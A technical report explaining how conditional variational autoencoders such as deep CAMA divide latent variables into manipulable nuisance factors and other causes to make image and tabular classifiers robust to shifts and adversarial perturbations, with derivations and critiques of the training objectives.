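# Separating nuisance factors in the latent space of conditional variational autoencoders for robust classification

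## Background: nuisance factors, variational autoencoders and classification by Bayes' rule

A nuisance factor is anything that changes an input without changing its correct class. For example, a handwritten 7 is still a 7 when it moves from the middle of an image to the corner. Classifiers that learn from examples often lose accuracy when such a factor varies. One proposed remedy uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that models how images of each class are generated. Besides the class, the model has latent variables, which are unobserved numbers that represent everything else that shapes the image. An undivided model keeps these variables in one group, while a divided model splits them into two parts, M and Z. M is for nuisance factors that someone could alter artificially, such as position, rotation and noise, and Z is for causes that the designers assume nobody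 can alter, such as handwriting style. They hope that a classifier built this way will keep its accuracy when a digit moves or an attacker tampers with it. The best-known design is deep CAMA, which Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) proposed in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*.

### Moved digits

Most of the experiments use MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, all roughly centred. In *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark that applies 31 kinds of corruption to these digits, a standard convolutional network correctly classified 99.22% of the clean test images but only 56.33% of the translated ones. None of the six models tested correctly classified more than 63.73% of the translated digits.

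Convolutional networks are not automatically invariant to an object's position, although they are often assumed to be. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, attribute this assumption partly to confusion between invariance and equivariance. A function is *invariant* to a shift if moving the input leaves the output unchanged, and *equivariant* if moving the input moves the output by the same amount. Convolution is equivariant, so when a 7 moves, the internal map of detected strokes moves with it. Later layers then receive a different pattern and need not give the same answer. Biscione and Bowers trained networks from scratch on objects at one spot on a large canvas and tested them on the same objects elsewhere. Two of the architectures performed at chance, and only DenseNet-121 did consistently well on most of the datasets. Networks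 that had first trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, did much better. A network can therefore learn invariance, although further training at a single location could partly undo it.

Partial invariance is easy to mistake for full invariance. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) defines a system as *fully* translation-invariant if it gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, and as *partially* invariant if it does so only for patterns like those in its training set. High accuracy on shifted MNIST digits after training on shifted MNIST digits is evidence only of partial invariance.

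Larger and newer models still have this problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024) found in *Lost in Translation* that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the representation of about 40% of test images in models such as open-CLIP and DINO-v2. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) asked a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, multiple-choice questions about images. For 16.8% of the images, at least one of the shifts they tried changed the model's answer. The answer changed from right to wrong in 694 cases and from wrong to right in 618, so average accuracy alone would have hidden most of the instability.

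Adding translated digits to the training data raises the *MNIST-C* network's accuracy on such digits to 99.07%, but this approach may not help with manipulations that nobody anticipated. Zhang and colleagues found that training on vertically shifted digits made a network worse at horizontally shifted ones, and this is their main motivation for a different kind of model. In *MNIST-C*, however, training on all the corruptions except translation still raised accuracy on translated digits from 56.33% to 87.39%. Those corruptions include rotation, scaling and shear, so a broad enough mixture, unlike a single shift direction, seems to help with a related factor missing from the training data.

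Another fix is to build the invariance into the network. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, replaced each map of detected features with its average over the whole image. On shifted ImageNet photographs, this cut the average loss of accuracy from 0.09 to between 0.05 and 0.06 in their two better variants. However, averaging over positions only addresses changes in position, so rotation and noise need other methods. A divided model is intended to be more general, since one set of latent variables is supposed to absorb many nuisance factors, including some absent from training.

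### Attacked digits

Everything so far concerns *shifted inputs*, which change in a way that does not depend on the classifier, such as when the 7 moves three pixels left. An *attacked input* has been altered on purpose, usually slightly, to make a particular classifier fail. *Robust accuracy* is accuracy on attacked inputs, and *clean accuracy* is accuracy on unaltered ones.

Two attacks recur in this literature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It calculates once how the classifier's loss (its measure of error) changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps like this and, after each one, brings the image back within a fixed distance of the original.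 Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that PGD is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be.

Attacks do far more damage than random noise. One network in the FGSM paper misclassified 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits, even though people can still read those digits easily. Training on attacked digits reduced the error to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%, because random changes mostly cancel out while an attacker's changes add up. Mądry and colleagues therefore define robustness by the worst case, as the highest loss that any permitted alteration can produce for each image, averaged over images. A test with moved digits is milder because the changes are not chosen to target the classifier, and success on one test does not imply success on the other.

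### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from the code. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, turns this idea into a probability model. It has three components:

- The *prior*, p(z), is a distribution over codes z, typically a standard Gaussian in which each coordinate independently has mean 0 and variance 1.
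- The *decoder*, p(x|z), is a neural network that takes a code and produces a distribution over images x.
- The *encoder*, q(z|x), is a second network that takes an image and produces a distribution over the codes that could have generated it.

To generate an image, draw z from the prior and then x from the decoder. Training should make the observed images probable under this process, that is, make log p(x) large. But p(x) is an integral of p(x|z)p(z) over every possible code, and with a neural network inside the integral nobody can compute it. The encoder offers a way round. For any encoder at all,

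log p(x) = ELBO + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two coincide and never negative. The first term therefore cannot exceed log p(x), which gives it its name, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Unlike log p(x) itself, it is something one can estimate and maximise:

ELBO = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ),

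where E is the average over codes z drawn from the encoder. The first part is the *reconstruction term*. It is high if codes drawn for an image lead the decoder back to that image. The *KL term* is a charge for codes that stray from the prior. With Gaussian distributions, a coordinate to which the encoder assigns mean μ and standard deviation σ costs ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). If the encoder leaves a coordinate at μ = 0 and σ = 1, whatever the image, the coordinate costs nothing and carries no information. If it uses the coordinate to record that the 7 sits far to the left, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 say, the cost is about 2.3, and maximising the ELBO favours paying it only if knowing the position improves the reconstruction by more than that. Nothing in the formula dictates *which* coordinate records position, or stops position from mixing with slant and stroke width in all of them.

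Estimating the average E requires sampling z, and gradients ordinarily cannot pass through a random draw. The solution is to draw noise ε from a standard Gaussian and set z = μ + σε. The randomness is then confined to ε, so gradients can pass through μ and σ to the encoder. Kingma and Welling, who introduced this method for the variational autoencoder, found that one draw per image was enough when they trained on batches of 100.

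### Two models with one name

A VAE is *conditional* when its distributions depend on an additional variable. The name is used for two kinds of model that differ in what they generate.

Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, generate the image. Their model draws a class y from p(y), independently draws a code z from p(z), and produces the image from both through a decoder p(x|y,z). Since y already supplies the class, z is free to describe the rest, which in their digits is writing style. The joint probability of an image and its label is an integral over codes, as before:

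p(x,y) = p(y) ∫ p(x|y,z) p(z) dz.

With an encoder q(z|x,y) that now receives the label as well, the same reasoning gives the bound

log p(x,y) ≥ E[ log p(x|y,z) ] + log p(y) − KL( q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z) ).

This is the ELBO for a model with a single, undivided latent variable, and models that divide the latent space extend this objective. The gap between the two sides of the bound is KL( q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x,y) ), which is the encoder's error for that image and label. If the digits' position varies across the training images, z has to encode position as well as style.

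Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, generate the *output*. The image x is given, a code z comes from a prior p(z|x) that depends on the image, and the network produces y from p(y|x,z). They had in mind tasks with many acceptable outputs per input. In one experiment the model saw a single quadrant of a digit and drew the other three, and different codes gave different completions, so that a 3 might turn into a 5. Their bound is

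log p(y|x) ≥ E[ log p(y|x,z) ] − KL( q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x) ).

The objective has no term for how well the model explains the image, and Sohn and colleagues note that they do not train it to reconstruct x. The encoder needs y, which is unknown at test time, so codes come from p(z|x) instead. If y is a class label, the result is a *discriminative classifier*, which maps the image directly to class probabilities, with some randomness in between. In this report, "conditional VAE" means the generative form, p(x|y,z), unless stated otherwise. The distinction matters because the baseline that Zhang and colleagues label CVAE is Sohn's form. A comparison with that baseline is between a generative model and a discriminative one, so it cannot isolate the effect of dividing the latent variables.

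### Choosing a class by Bayes' rule

A *generative classifier* models how each class produces inputs and then works backwards. Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x),

where p(x) is the sum of p(x|y)p(y) over all classes. Suppose the only classes are 4 and 9, that 60% of digits are 4s, and that a certain image has probability 0.002 under the model of 4s and 0.012 under the model of 9s. The products are 0.6 × 0.002 = 0.0012 and 0.4 × 0.012 = 0.0048. They sum to 0.006, so the image is a 4 with probability 0.2 and a 9 with probability 0.8. The greater frequency of 4s counts for something, but the image fits a 9 six times better.

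If all the training digits were centred, moving that 9 into a corner makes the image extremely improbable under both classes. The probabilities might fall to 0.000000003 for a 4 and 0.000000001 for a 9, but Bayes' rule still divides one product by the sum and returns "4" with probability 0.82. Being generative therefore does not by itself protect a classifier from a shift. A latent variable could protect it by accounting for the new position under either class, so that the comparison again depends on the shape of the digit.

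For a conditional VAE, p(x|y) contains the integral over codes, so applying Bayes' rule needs an approximation. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) run the encoder once for each candidate class, draw ten codes each time, and average the ratio p(x,z,y)/q(z|x,y) over the draws. The average estimates p(x,y), and normalising across classes gives an estimate of p(y|x). They report evidence that such classifiers resist attacks better. One could replace the average with the ELBO of each class, but this could rank the classes wrongly. In the example with the centred 9, the two log-probabilities differ by log 4, about 1.39. If the encoder's error were greater than that for 9s and negligible for 4s, the ELBO would be higher for 4 than for 9.

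A trained generative model does not have to be used for classification. Kingma and colleagues predicted the labels of new images with an auxiliary discriminative classifier, q(y|x), and added a term to the objective so that it would learn from labelled data. This choice does not arise in Sohn's form. As Li and colleagues point out, the probability of the image in that form is a common factor that cancels between classes, so the prediction does not depend on whether the image resembles anything in the training data.

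### Disentanglement and intervention

A latent representation is *disentangled* if separate parts of it correspond to separate factors of the input. In a disentangled code for digits, changing one part moves a 7 across the image without altering its slant, and changing another part alters the slant without moving the digit. Disentanglement does not guarantee invariance, because the classifier may still use the coordinates that store position, in which case moving the digit can change the answer. A network can also come close to invariance without a disentangled code, by averaging over positions. Divided models are designed to achieve invariance through disentanglement, which requires a further argument that one leads to the other.

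That argument uses the idea of an *intervention*, written do(m), which sets the variable M to the value m regardless of what would normally determine it. This differs from observing that M = m. Suppose 10% of the digits in a collection are 7s, but 30% of those on the left side of the image are, because one contributor wrote many 7s on the left. A digit observed on the left is then a 7 with probability 0.3. If somebody instead picks digits at random and *moves* them to the left, the probability stays at 0.1, because their new position is not evidence of their class. A classifier that has learned the accidental link between position and class will make mistakes on the moved digits. If nothing in the model influences M, intervening and observing give the same probabilities. Zhang and colleagues use this to replace p(x,y|do(m)) with the ordinary conditional probability p(x,y|m), which a VAE can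 handle.

Zhang and colleagues define a valid manipulation as an intervention on M, such as moving a digit, that leaves the class and the other causes unchanged. FGSM and PGD may not qualify, because both compute the change from the classifier's loss on the true label. The change therefore depends on both the class and the classifier under attack, and Zhang and colleagues concede that it might even alter the correct class. They still test deep CAMA against both attacks, but their causal argument was made for manipulations like moving a digit.

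## The two-part model and how it classifies an input

Deep CAMA (deep causal manipulation augmented model) treats an image X as the effect of its class Y, the manipulable factors M and the remaining factors Z. Zhang and colleagues draw the boundary between M and Z according to what someone could change in the setting where the classifier will be used, so it depends on the application. They place handwriting style in Z, but a designer worried about someone thickening strokes in an image editor would have reason to move stroke thickness into M.

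M and Z are each a single block of numbers, so position, rotation and noise all share M. Zhang and colleagues concede that this simplifies the true causal graph and that some applications may need a more detailed one.

### Which changes count as valid

A valid manipulation changes M but not Y or Z. Adding a bar to a 1 so that it becomes a 7 is invalid because it changes Y. Having someone else write the 7 is also invalid because it changes Z.

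The definition is useful because of an assumption called modularity, under which giving M a new value does not change the process by which Y, Z and M jointly produce X. If a model has learned that process, it only has to infer the new value of M when a digit is moved. A real network learns from limited data and may be wrong about values of M absent from that data, so Zhang and colleagues add test-time fine-tuning.

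Deep CAMA's graph has no arrow into M, but in the training data the class might influence M, or a hidden common cause might influence both, as with the contributor who wrote many 7s on the left. Zhang and colleagues draw graphs for both cases but set them aside, arguing that an intervention overrides whatever normally determines M. This argument fits test images that someone has shifted without regard to their class, but not images from a faulty scanner that shifts only the 7s. Zhang and colleagues leave such class-dependent manipulations to future work.

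Zhang and colleagues treat attacks such as FGSM and PGD less consistently. When they set out the definition, they describe adversarial attacks as a specific type of intervention on M, chosen to deceive a classifier. They raise their doubt about validity only when they run the attacks, and in the conclusion they say that their design excludes gradient-based attacks.

The later statements fit the graph better. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), which shares an author with deep CAMA, gives the graph that an attack requires. In that graph, arrows run from the original image, the label and the target classifier's parameters into a perturbation E, and the attacked image combines E with the original. Deep CAMA's graph has no node for the target's parameters and only one image. For it to represent an attack, M would have to depend on the image that M helps to produce.

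Zhang, Gong and colleagues also argue that attacks too small to notice hardly alter nuisance factors. They say such attacks succeed because classifiers rely on accidental associations between those factors and the label. If they are right, an attacked image contains little change for M to represent, and something other than the causal graph must explain any robustness that deep CAMA shows against attacks.

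### The formula and the encoder

The graph translates into a joint probability:

p(x,y,z,m) = p(m) p(z) p(y) p(x|y,z,m).

This formula does not say which latent variables should hold position. Join z and m into one longer vector and the result is the undivided model of Kingma and colleagues. Exchange the names M and Z and nothing changes. One reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues accordingly called it a conditional VAE with a decomposed latent space. Whatever gives M and Z different roles has to come from outside the formula. Much of it comes from training, where M takes a null value for clean images, and some comes from the encoder:

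q(z,m|x,y) = q(m|x) q(z|x,y,m).

The encoder infers M from the image alone, then infers Z from the image, the class and the value of M. If the class is 7 and M indicates that the digit is on the left, z does not need to encode either fact, because the encoder already receives both as inputs.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the class adds nothing about M once the image is known, so they leave y out of q(m|x). They say this allows the model to learn unseen manipulations. Labels are available in training but not at test time, and a network that takes only x as input can run on an unlabelled image, and adapt to it, without first guessing the class. M could still contain class information, however, because the class is visible in the image.

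The assumption contradicts the model's graph, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Y and M are independent until the image is observed, and then become dependent because both helped cause it. For example, if some digits are upside down, an image that looks like a 6 could be an upright 6 or an upside-down 9. Knowing the class would settle the rotation, but q(m|x) is not conditioned on the class. If it infers "upright", the classifier compares an upright 6 with an upright 9 and chooses 6, however common upside-down 9s are.

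Webb, Goliński and colleagues (2017) explain in *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference* that an encoder that assumes independences absent from the generative model cannot represent the true distribution of the latent variables, even with networks of unlimited size. They add that such an encoder can also harm the generative model trained alongside it. By their criterion, deep CAMA's encoder lacks one link, from y to m, which q(m|x,y) would add.

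For moved digits, the omission probably does little harm. A digit's position can be inferred with little knowledge of its class, and a clear image nearly determines the class anyway. The omission is riskier for rotation, because a rotated 6 can look like a 9, and for any other distortion that makes one class resemble another.

### Separate networks for Y, Z and M

The decoder has a separate branch for each cause, and a merging network that combines their outputs into an image. The encoder consists of two further networks. For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used these sizes:

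| Network | Input | Layers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder branch for Y | class (10 numbers) | 2 layers of 500 units | features of the class |
| Decoder branch for Z | z (64 numbers) | 2 layers of 500 units | features of the style |
| Decoder branch for M | m (32 numbers) | 4 layers of 500 units | features of the manipulation |
| Merging network | the three sets of features | 1 projection layer, 3 deconvolutional layers | distribution over images |
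| Encoder for M | image | 3 convolutional blocks, 1 layer of 500 units | mean and log-variance of m |
| Encoder for Z | image, then class and m | 3 convolutional blocks, 2 layers of 500 units | mean and log-variance of z |

The projection layer arranges the features in a 4 by 4 grid, and the deconvolutional layers enlarge the grid into an image. The one experiment on photographs, which classifies each picture as an aeroplane or a frog, doubles Z to 128 numbers and M to 64.

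Because the decoder has separate branches, fine-tuning at test time can update M's branch and M's encoder without changing the branches that turn a class or a style into features. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the merging network shallow and the branches deep to limit the harm fine-tuning might do to the rest of the model. The reasoning seems to be that if the causes interact only in a few final layers, a change to M's features is less likely to disturb what the model has learned about digits. In the MNIST version, however, the merging network has four layers, while the branches for Y and Z have only two each.

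Separate branches alone do not prevent Z from encoding nuisance information. All three feed the same merging network, so the decoder could take a digit's position from z as easily as from m. The reviewer who described the model as a conditional VAE made the same point about Zhang and colleagues' training objective and suggested explicitly encouraging Z and M to be independent.

### From an image to a class

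The model predicts as Li and colleagues do, by sampling latent codes to score each class, but it also uses a value of m. The test image might be, for example, a 7 that someone has moved to the left.

1. The encoder for M reads the image and produces a distribution, from which the procedure draws one value, m. If M has learned its role, m represents "left".
2. For each candidate class, from 0 to 9, the encoder for Z reads the image, that class and the same m. The procedure draws K values of z for each class. Those for class 1 describe the style in which someone might have written a 1 that looks like this.
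3. The decoder combines each z with its class and the common m, and computes how probable the test image is under that combination. It should now be comparing a 7 on the left with a 1 on the left, so the difference in position no longer counts against either.
4. Each class receives a score, S(y), which adds up the results of its K draws. A softmax of the log scores turns them into class probabilities.

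In symbols, with the sum running over the K values of z drawn for class y,

S(y) = Σ p(x|y,z,m) p(y) p(z) / q(z|x,y,m).

The encoder samples some values of z more often than others, and dividing by q keeps those values from counting too heavily.

The softmax exponentiates each log score, which undoes the logarithm, and divides by the total. The probability of class y is therefore S(y) divided by the sum of all ten scores. Li and colleagues also divide each class's sum by K, but this doesn't change the probabilities because K is the same for every class.

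The score contains neither p(m) nor q(m|x), although an estimate of p(x,y) needs both. A complete calculation would multiply every score by

w = p(m) / q(m|x),

which corrects for the way m was drawn. But w depends only on m and the image, and all ten classes share the same m and the same image. It therefore cancels:

w S(y) / [w S(0) + … + w S(9)] = S(y) / [S(0) + … + S(9)].

If each class had its own m, w would differ between classes and the calculation would have to include it. The calculation would also have to include w if the procedure drew several values of m and added up their scores, because a value that the encoder proposes too often would need a smaller weight.

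Only the factor that depends on m alone disappears. The decoder and the encoder for Z still use the value of m, so a bad draw can change the predicted class. As K grows, the calculation approaches p(y|x,m), the probability of each class given that particular m, rather than p(y|x), which averages over all possible values of M. The two should nearly agree when q(m|x) puts most of its probability on the correct value. If q(m|x) splits its probability between "upright" and "upside down", two runs on the same image may draw different values and return different classes.

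The number of draws of z also affects the class probabilities. Suppose that 7 and 1 are the only plausible classes, that K is 3, and that the terms in the sum have logarithms −90, −93 and −98 for 7, and −95, −96 and −99 for 1. The largest term dominates each sum, and 7 gets a probability of 99%. With only one draw per class, if the terms had been −98 for 7 and −95 for 1, 7 would have got a probability of 5%. The meta-reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues asked how sensitive the final result is to this sampling.

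Training and prediction also differ in the labels given to the encoder for Z. In ordinary training it receives each image with its true label, but at test time nine of its ten calls pair the image with a wrong label. It has not been trained to find the style of 1 that best explains a picture of a 7, so it may produce poor values of z and leave the score for 1 too low. This error helps when the image is a clear 7, because it lowers the scores of the wrong classes. But if the shift has made the true class look unfamiliar as well, the encoder may also produce poor values of z for that class and lower its score.

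Classifying an image this way takes more computation than using an ordinary classifier, which passes the image through its network once. Zhang and colleagues don't specify K, the number of draws, in their formula. With the ten draws that Li and colleagues used, ten classes require 10 × 10 = 100 decoder passes for each image. The separate branches reduce the computation somewhat, because M's branch needs to run only once and Y's branch ten times. Z's branch and the merging network still run 100 times. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of classes, so 1,000 classes would require 10,000 passes per image.

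### Tables of measurements

Zhang and colleagues also designed a version for tabular data, such as medical records. In an image classifier the whole image is X. In a table, some columns may be causes of the target and others its effects, and the model treats them differently. It uses three groups of columns:

- *Parents*, A, are direct causes of the target Y. If Y is whether a patient has an infection, recent exposure to an infected person is a parent.
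- *Children*, X, are direct effects of Y, such as temperature or reported pain.
- *Co-parents*, C, are other direct causes of those effects. A drug that lowers fever is a co-parent, because it changes the temperature without changing whether the patient has the infection.

Together these groups form the *Markov blanket* of Y. Once their values are known, no other variable in the causal graph adds information about Y. The joint probability becomes

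p(x,y,z,m,a,c) = p(a) p(c) p(m) p(z) p(y|a) p(x|y,c,z,m),

and the encoder becomes q(m|x) q(z|x,y,m,a,c). M still depends on X alone. It is meant to absorb direct changes to the children, as when patients at a new clinic use the pain scale differently and report higher numbers for the same pain.

A valid manipulation may now change X or C, provided that it leaves Y and the effect of Y on X intact. Changing A is off limits, because that could change the true value of Y. Changes to C need no latent variable, because the model observes C directly and takes it into account. Bayes' rule gives

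p(y|a,x,c) = p(y|a) p(x|y,c) / Σ p(y′|a) p(x|y′,c),

where the sum runs over every possible value y′ of the target. Both p(a) and p(c) have cancelled.

Suppose a patient's exposure implies a 20% chance of infection. Without the fever drug, 10% of infected people and 95% of uninfected people have a normal temperature. With the drug, the figures are 70% and 98%. A normal temperature lowers the chance of infection to about 3% for someone who has not taken the drug, but only to 15% for someone who has. These probabilities stay the same if the drug is rare at the hospital that supplied the training data and common at the next one, because they don't depend on p(c). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is perfectly robust to changes in C if it has learned p(x|y,c) perfectly. This is hard to achieve when C takes values far outside the training data, because the network has had no such examples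 to learn from.

The measurement version of deep CAMA needs the input columns sorted into A, C and X, whereas an ordinary discriminative network takes all three as one long input. Zhang and colleagues assume that domain experts or a causal discovery algorithm will supply the graph needed for this sorting. They found no real dataset with a known causal graph, so they generated one with five classes, five parent values, five co-parents and ten children. They kept Z and M the same sizes as for MNIST, so 96 latent numbers help to account for ten observed ones.

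If temperature is wrongly listed as a co-parent, the model assumes that it is unrelated to infection until the other symptoms are taken into account. Temperature can then affect the prediction only by changing what those symptoms imply about infection. M also can't account for the error of a faulty thermometer, because its encoder takes only the children as input. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately misplaced variables, the model became less robust as the number of mistakes rose, but with only a few it still did better than the discriminative network.

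The data cannot always reveal such mistakes. With only two variables, p(y)p(x|y) and p(x)p(y|x) are two ways of writing the same joint distribution, so a table of infections and temperatures is equally compatible with either one causing the other. Determining which causes the other requires an experiment or an assumption from outside the table.

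## Training signals that assign nuisance factors to one part

Deep CAMA's formula treats M and Z alike, so its training has to determine which of them stores a digit's position. Maximising the ELBO does not ensure that M does. Suppose digits appear at ten equally likely positions. The position then carries ln 10, or about 2.30, nats of information (the unit used with natural logarithms). As Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026) point out in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, the average KL term of a VAE equals the information that the code holds about the image, plus any mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. Storing the position therefore adds at least 2.30 nats to the KL terms. If M and Z both have standard Gaussian priors, the increase is the same whichever one stores it. Storing it in both adds 4.61 nats and improves the reconstruction no further,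 so training discourages a second copy but does not favour M over Z for the first.

*Leakage* is nuisance information in a part of the latent space that should not hold it. To prevent leakage, designers add labels, constraints or penalties that favor encoding a nuisance factor in one chosen part.

### A null value for clean images

Zhang and colleagues add a single bit per training image, which records whether the image is clean or manipulated. For a clean image they set M to a null value, m = 0, and maximise

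ELBO(x, y, do(m=0)) = E[ log p(x|y,z,m=0) ] + log p(y) − KL( q(z|x,y,m=0) ‖ p(z) ).

This is the bound for an undivided model with one extra input that always equals zero. For a manipulated image, the encoder infers m, and the bound gains a KL term for it:

ELBO(x, y) = E[ log p(x|y,z,m) ] + log p(y) − KL( q(m|x) ‖ p(m) ) − E[ KL( q(z|x,y,m) ‖ p(z) ) ].

The complete objective mixes the two averages with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

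λ × (average of ELBO(x, y, do(m=0)) over clean images) + (1 − λ) × (average of ELBO(x, y) over manipulated images).

If the experimenters know which value of M produced a manipulation, they can set M to that value instead of inferring it. Zhang and colleagues mention this option but did not use it in their experiments. The original and shifted training sets can contain different digits, so training does not require each digit in both forms. It also does not require labels for the size or direction of a shift.

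Because M takes the same null value for every clean image, Z has to account for everything that varies among them apart from class. Clean MNIST digits are all roughly centred but differ in slant and stroke width, so Z learns those differences. Position varies only among the manipulated digits, which leaves it available for M. This division need not match the causal definition, by which M holds whatever someone could alter. If ordinary photographs all count as clean, for example, Z has to encode the object's position because it varies between them, even though anyone could shift the picture. The signal therefore suits MNIST better than it suits photographs.

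Contrastive analysis, which compares two datasets, relies on the same kind of binary label. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (He, Lesné and colleagues, 2025) separates factors that two datasets share from factors specific to one of them, using only the label of which dataset each image came from. *CASL-VAE* (2026) explicitly assumes that the common latent variable fully encodes the variation in the reference dataset and that the salient variables model what is specific to the other. In these terms, deep CAMA's clean images are the reference set, Z is the common part and M is the salient part. *SAGE* (2026) lists neuroimaging and the discovery of disease subgroups as applications, where the salient part is usually what researchers want to study, whereas in deep CAMA the salient part should not affect the prediction.

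Setting M to its null value, m = 0, for clean images allows M to encode position but does not force it to. A decoder could draw a centred digit whenever m = 0 and otherwise take the position from z, with a training loss no higher than that of the intended arrangement. On MNIST, M has 32 coordinates, and a random draw from a 32-dimensional standard Gaussian nearly always lies roughly 5.7 units from zero. The decoder can therefore distinguish a manipulated image from a clean one even if M follows its prior exactly and carries no other information. The reviewer who called the model of Zhang and colleagues a conditional VAE was therefore right to warn that Z "may still encode some nuisance information".

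After training the model on both kinds of image, Zhang and colleagues gave it shifted digits, set m = 0 and had the decoder redraw them. The digits kept their identity and moved to the centre, which they take as confirmation that the model has separated style from shift. The result shows that setting M to its null value removes the shift, but a model that keeps position in Z could pass the same test, because its decoder also draws centred digits whenever m = 0. A more informative test would exchange the values of m between two digits shifted to different places. The digits should change places if M holds position and stay where they are if Z does.

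With only clean training images, the model learns even less about what M should represent. The first of the two bounds does not contain q(m|x), so in the MNIST version the encoder for M keeps its random starting weights, and M's branch of the decoder receives only zeros. Only fine-tuning on test images can then give M a meaning.

### A recorded nuisance factor

If someone has recorded the nuisance factor itself, the two parts no longer compete on equal terms. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, feed the recorded value, n, directly to the decoder. It might be the direction of the light in a photograph of a face, or a person's gender in a credit record. The basic bound is

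log p(x|n) ≥ E[ log p(x|z,n) ] − KL( q(z|x,n) ‖ p(z) ).

The decoder receives n directly, which adds nothing to the KL term. If n is one of ten equally likely positions, also storing it in z adds 2.30 nats to the KL term without improving reconstruction, so training here favours removing nuisance information from z.

This becomes harder when n correlates with the class. Removing n may then remove information about the class as well, so Louizos and colleagues add a second layer of latent variables. The class and a code z₂ generate z₁, and z₁ and n together generate the image. A classifier q(y|z₁), trained jointly with the rest, keeps class information in z₁. But the classifier also creates a reason to store n. If most of the digits on the left are 7s, a z₁ that records "left" predicts 7s better. Louizos and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty. For a nuisance factor with two values, they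 maximise

ELBO + α E[ log q(y|z₁) ] − β MMD( codes z₁ with n = 0, codes z₁ with n = 1 ).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) averages a large set of features over each group of codes and measures the distance between the averages. With suitable features and unlimited data, this distance is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution. For factors with more than two values, the penalty compares the codes for each value with all the codes together.

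The encoder of this model takes n as an input, so it needs the nuisance value of every test image too. For a moved digit, someone would have to supply its position before the model could classify it. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, avoid this with an encoder that reads only the image. They penalise the mutual information I(z,n), which measures in nats how much the code reveals about the nuisance factor. Since the encoder computes z from the image alone, n adds nothing about z once the image is known, and

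I(z,n) = I(z,x) − I(z,x|n).

In words, what z reveals about n is everything that z reveals about the image, minus what z would still reveal to someone who already knew n. Neither quantity is easy to compute, but a decoder that receives n gives an upper bound:

I(z,n) ≤ E[ KL( q(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) ] − E[ log p(x|z,n) ] − H(x|n).

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and H(x|n) is a constant that training can ignore. Subtracting λ times this bound from the ELBO gives the quantity that Moyer and colleagues maximise:

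E[ (1 + λ) log p(x|z,n) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) − λ KL( q(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) ].

The KL terms favour a code that contains little, and the reconstruction term favours one that contains whatever the decoder lacks. Since the decoder already has n, the code can drop it without making the reconstruction worse. For classification, Moyer and colleagues use a version that replaces the ordinary ELBO with a label predictor:

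E[ log p(y|z) − (β + λ) KL( q(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) + λ log p(x|z,n) ].

Only the encoder and the predictor p(y|z) are necessary at test time, and neither takes n as an input.

### Domain labels and three groups

Often nobody has recorded the nuisance factor, but the source of each image is known. Blood cells from different patients take up a stain differently, for instance, and hospitals store the patient's identity anyway. Researchers call such a source a *domain*. Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues (2019), in *DIVA*, use the domain label d and the class label y to train a model with three latent groups: z_d for the domain, z_y for the class and z_x for any remaining variation. Three separate encoders read the image, and one decoder combines their codes. The bound is

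L(d,x,y) = E[ log p(x|z_d,z_x,z_y) ] − β KL( q(z_d|x) ‖ p(z_d|d) ) − β KL( q(z_x|x) ‖ p(z_x) ) − β KL( q(z_y|x) ‖ p(z_y|y) ).

Two auxiliary classifiers complete the objective, which training maximises:

F(d,x,y) = L(d,x,y) + α_d E[ log q(d|z_d) ] + α_y E[ log q(y|z_y) ].

Because the priors p(z_d|d) and p(z_y|y) depend on the labels, domain information incurs the smallest KL penalty when it is stored in z_d. Suppose the domains are the ten positions, each equally common in every class. The prior for z_d has a different location for each position, so an encoder can match that prior and record the position with no KL penalty. Recording it in z_x or z_y would add a penalty of at least 2.30β nats. The auxiliary classifiers also directly reward domain information in z_d and class information in z_y.

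No term directly penalises domain information in z_y, as Ilse and colleagues acknowledge. This matters if domain and class correlate. In the rotated-MNIST experiments, which treat each rotation angle as a domain, α_y is 3,500 for fully labelled data, while β rises from 0 to 1 during the first 100 epochs. At those weights, storing 2.30 nats of domain information in z_y improves the training objective if it raises the average log-probability of the correct class by as little as 0.001. For their malaria experiments, Ilse and colleagues chose ten patients with similar proportions of infected cells, and they describe such similarity as necessary for generalising to new domains.

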